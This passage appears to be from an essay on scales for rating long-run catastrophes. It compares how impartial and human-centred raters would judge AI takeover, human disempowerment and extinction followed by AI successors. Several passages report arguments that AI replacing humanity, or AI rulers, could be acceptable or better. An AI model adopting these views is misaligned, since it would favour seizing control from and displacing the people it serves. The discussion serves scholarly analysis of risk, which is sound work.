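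Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. The researchers call this an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers think this could end in extinction.

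The human-centred rater would accept their verdict on relative disempowerment. The impartial rater would first ask what the AI systems do with everything they control. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a version in which a misaligned AI keeps humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas, and makes nothing else of value. They estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach, so happy people confined to one would have a negligible share of the attainable wellbeing. The impartial rater would move that version from tier 1 to tier 5, while the human-centred rater would leave it in tier 4. A short description such as "comfortable but powerless" is therefore not enough to rate a case.

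*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to accounts in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems without challenging them. That objection may justify giving gradual disempowerment a lower probability, but it doesn't change its tier. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that delegating decisions isn't permanent disempowerment if people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

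Who takes power may also matter. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AI systems will probably behave more ethically than people on the whole, partly because developers often reward them for being kind and open-minded. But an AI that has seized power is not typical, and the seizure is evidence that its training failed. Raters who disagreed about whether AI rulers would be more ethical would give different tiers to two dictatorships, one human and one AI, that looked identical from outside.

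### Whether AI successors could make up for extinction

The raters disagree most, by four tiers, about extinction followed by a happy AI civilisation. Several philosophers hold views close to the impartial rater's. Greaves thinks that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if AI replaces humans as the dominant species, as long as the successors are intelligent and sentient. Even AI systems that feel nothing might be acceptable if they created large numbers of beings with good lives.

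Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* goes further and argues that humanity should bring about its own replacement. The argument assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait and without human faults such as cruelty and ageing. Most people agree that we shouldn't greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice affects who will exist. Shiller sees no good reason to reject the counterpart principle that we should greatly benefit future generations when this requires only a small sacrifice from us. He concludes that artificial beings should take our place, because resources are limited and artificial beings could use them to live better lives.

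On this view, the survival of ordinary humans could count as a serious loss. If artificial lives would have been ten times as good for the same resources, a future that people kept for themselves would have a tenth of the best attainable value. A rater who held this view would record a loss of 90 per cent, on the boundary between tiers 4 and 5, while the human-centred rater would record none.

Shiller has in mind a gradual replacement in which each human generation is smaller than the last, and he doesn't defend killing anyone. His principle applies only if the harm to existing people is small. The impartial rater would put both the gradual replacement and a massacre in tier 1, because about eight billion lives are a tiny fraction of such a large future. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the impartial view. Because the tier doesn't distinguish the two cases, the death toll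 has to appear next to it.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay by Barnett, compares how several moral views would judge AI systems that don't share human preferences. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, has no clear reason to prefer a human civilisation to an AI one. Barnett notes that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid strike, probably wouldn't leave the universe empty. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would regret their deaths, but would also weigh the harm of delaying medical progress. Someone who wants to preserve the human species might accept a century's delay in curing ageing if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects this last view as speciesist.

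Much of the disagreement is about facts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks that people who welcome AI successors imagine them as children, when they might be more like an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising profit. Barnett replies that even such systems could be conscious and get satisfaction from reaching their goals. Consciousness has arguably evolved more than once, in octopuses and in our own ancestors, and AI systems trained on human data may pick up human ideas of what is valuable. These are reasons not to assume that an AI civilisation would be worthless, but they don't show that it would flourish. Raters should therefore put conscious and unconscious successors in separate tiers, and forecasters should say how likely each is.

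*Eigenism* (2026) raises a different difficulty. It holds that new minds come to matter to us by becoming part of our society, not simply by multiplying, and that AI systems shouldn't have much autonomy until then. On this view, two identical AI civilisations could belong in different tiers if one grew out of human society and the other destroyed it. Raters would then need more than a description of the final state.

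The ratings would also change if opinions about AI successors did. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments from public debate, found four speakers who hoped that AI would carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the idea of letting AI succeed humanity has gained momentum in recent years. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit predicts that such ideas will spread because they present a frightening prospect as heroic or inevitable. If so, their popularity would be weak evidence that they are true. But the belief that only humans matter may be just as comforting, so the argument doesn't favour either rater.

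### Views that don't fit the scale

Both raters think that extinction followed by nothing is bad mainly because of the future it prevents. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls this a further-loss view and contrasts it with two others. On equivalence views, which Torres shares, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that going extinct involves, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed, although most supporters oppose killing anyone to achieve this.

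Someone with an equivalence view would find the trial scale badly distorted, because it puts the pandemic, with 500 million deaths, in tier 0 and extinction, with eight billion, in tier 5. On that view, extinction would be only roughly sixteen times as bad. A pro-extinctionist would reject the calculation itself, because it defines a total loss as the loss of humanity's future.

Greaves accepts that defining catastrophe by the badness of extinction works only for people who think extinction is enormously bad. Others would need a different benchmark. They might still agree that a permanent totalitarian regime would be terrible, so a description of what happened would be more useful to them than a percentage of value lost.

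The human-centred view has a weakness that doesn't show up in the six cases. Suppose everyone dies and the AI civilisation that follows consists of minds in constant agony. The impartial rater would put this in tier 6. The human-centred rater would leave it in tier 5, because on that view artificial minds don't count. Few people who put humanity first would want to ignore that much suffering. They could count artificial suffering without counting artificial happiness, but they would have to say so before rating anything.

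### Whether anyone could check the ratings

Astronomers learn whether an asteroid has missed, but nobody can observe a loss that lasts for millions of years, so nobody can find out whether raters who choose tier 4 are usually right.

Some parts of a rating can be checked, even though nobody can yet observe the long-run outcome it describes. A designer could write twenty detailed cases, give them to ten people who share an ethical view, and count how often they choose the same tier. If they often disagree, the definitions are unclear. Forecasters can also predict earlier events, such as whether a regime will survive its first ten years, and those predictions can be tested. Binary and continuous descriptions are no easier to verify, since nobody can observe a "permanent" loss of potential or a loss of exactly 37 per cent either.

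This reply is a stronger defence of the tiers than of the probabilities. A good record on ten-year forecasts is little evidence that someone can predict whether a regime will last a million years. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path. Users can reasonably trust a careful rating of a hypothetical outcome and still doubt any probability assigned to it.

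### Ethical assumptions in the cutoffs

The percentages depend on what the rater counts as the best attainable future. If humanity lived happily on Earth for as long as possible and never settled space, the human-centred rater would see no loss. The impartial rater would put the same outcome in tier 5, together with extinction, because humanity could have filled 10²² star systems. Most people would find it absurd to put those two outcomes in the same tier.

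Defenders of the scale can answer that a binary concept also depends on ethical assumptions, which its users usually leave unstated. Even "extinction" isn't a purely factual term. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the question of whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computer emulations of them were still running. Publishing ratings under at least two stated ethical views makes such assumptions visible.

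Wide tiers also mean that people who agree on what matters can often agree on a tier without settling how much each thing matters. The human-centred rater gives half of the future's value to people's control over it. If the share were 15 or 85 per cent, comfort without power would still be in tier 4, because that tier runs from 10 to 90 per cent. No choice of cutoffs would help people agree on a tier if they disagreed about whether artificial minds matter at all.

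### Complacency

The label "Tier 3 of 6" is misleading because it may sound like something governments can put off. If ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each over the next million years, there will be 100 trillion lives, and a tier 3 loss of 5 per cent would be equivalent to losing five trillion of them, about 600 times the number of people alive today. "Tier 0" is even more misleading, because 0 means no hazard on the Torino scale and no safety significance on INES, but here it could include a nuclear war.

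The usual defence is that a binary concept is worse in this respect, since it doesn't grade anything below its cutoff. That is true for researchers who already know the concept, but it is less convincing for the public, because the hurricane experiment suggested that a modest category number can make people less willing to evacuate. A designer could replace the 0 with the word "Recovered" and print an example of a loss that size next to each of the other tiers. If readers still took tier 3 for a minor problem, it would be better not to use the scale in public.

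### Who may assign a tier

Most of the people affected by a long-run outcome don't exist yet, so they can't help rate it. The people who study such outcomes are also an unusual group. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. It reports that most of the research comes from the United States and Britain, that a small group of authors wrote many of the articles, and that the gender balance is highly unequal. Definitions of the main terms also vary.

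One option is to let anyone rate the same cases using a published definition, which requires no special authority. A website could show the results by ethical view, country and profession without declaring a winner. This works well for a research tool, but using a tier to restrict what people may do would need a decision by a legitimate public body. AI developers shouldn't have the final say on tiers because they would have a conflict of interest, as nuclear operators would if they graded their own accidents.

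### Four columns and no total

A scale could instead describe what happens to several things people value, without giving an overall number, as the IPCC does with its reasons for concern. This table describes the same six cases in four columns. "Welfare" means the wellbeing of all conscious beings, compared with the best attainable future.

| Case | Human survival | Human control | Welfare | Recoverability |
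|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Kept | Kept | Kept | Recovered |
| Pandemic and recovery | Kept | Kept | Kept | Recovered |
| Regime costing 5% | Kept | Reduced | Reduced | Permanent |
| Comfort without power | Kept | Lost | Kept | Permanent |
| Extinction, happy AI civilisation | Lost | Lost | Kept | Permanent |
| Extinction, then nothing | Lost | Lost | Lost | Permanent |

The two raters could agree on every entry, because the columns record what happened, not how much each part matters. They could also see where their ethical views affect the rankings. Extinction followed by nothing is at least as bad as every other case in every column, and neither rater puts any case in a higher tier than it. But the regime damages welfare more than comfort without power does, and damages human control less. These two cases can't be ranked from the columns alone, and the raters rank them in opposite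 orders. The same is true of the regime and extinction followed by a happy AI civilisation.

Sienicki and Sienicki give some support to this approach. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that may overlap, and warn that avoiding one doesn't mean avoiding the others. A recoverability column also suits people who want to keep many futures possible while society works out what it values. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* includes keeping those futures open among its suggested aims.

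The columns overlap, as the IPCC's do, because human extinction also ends human control. They are also vague, since "reduced" could mean a welfare loss of 5 or 85 per cent. A designer could fix the vagueness by using the trial scale's cutoffs in the welfare column, where a percentage makes the most sense, and plain words in the others. For cases that involve AI successors, the columns seem better than a single tier, because they show a disagreement that the tier would hide.

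### Matching the description to the use

A law needs a yes-or-no criterion, because an official has to know whether a duty applies. ARCHES suggests that people may agree more easily on which scenarios count as human extinction than on what benefits humanity. But a legal duty has to apply before extinction happens and before anyone can prove that a loss is permanent, so the criterion should be something people can observe, such as whether a developer can still shut down its system.

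A binary question loses information about what forecasters expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Two researchers who shared the invented forecast above could give different answers, one 20 per cent and the other 30 per cent, depending on whether they thought comfort without power was severe enough to include. Separate probabilities for several outcomes would show which they meant.

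Tiers are least useful for choosing between projects. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, recommends improving the futures in which people survive, as well as preventing those with roughly no value. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and the futures that avoid it have an average value of 1. One project raises the chance to 90.5 per cent, which is worth 0.005. Another makes every future that avoids catastrophe 1 per cent better, which is worth 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The second project is worth more, but it might not move any future into a different tier.

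The improvement may not be exactly 1 per cent. If it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 per cent, the second project is worth between 0.0018 and 0.018, and either project could be better. The calculation still shows that the funder needs to find out whether the improvement is likely to exceed about 0.56 per cent.

| Use | Best description | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Tiered, with advice and a separate probability | A few named levels are easy to remember, and people respond to the advice |
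| Legal trigger | Binary | A duty either applies or doesn't, and a court needs a fact it can check |
| Forecasting | Tiered, with a probability for each tier and each concrete outcome | Shows which outcomes a forecaster expects without asking for precision that nobody has |
| Choosing between projects | Continuous, given as a range | Small changes within a tier can decide which project is better |
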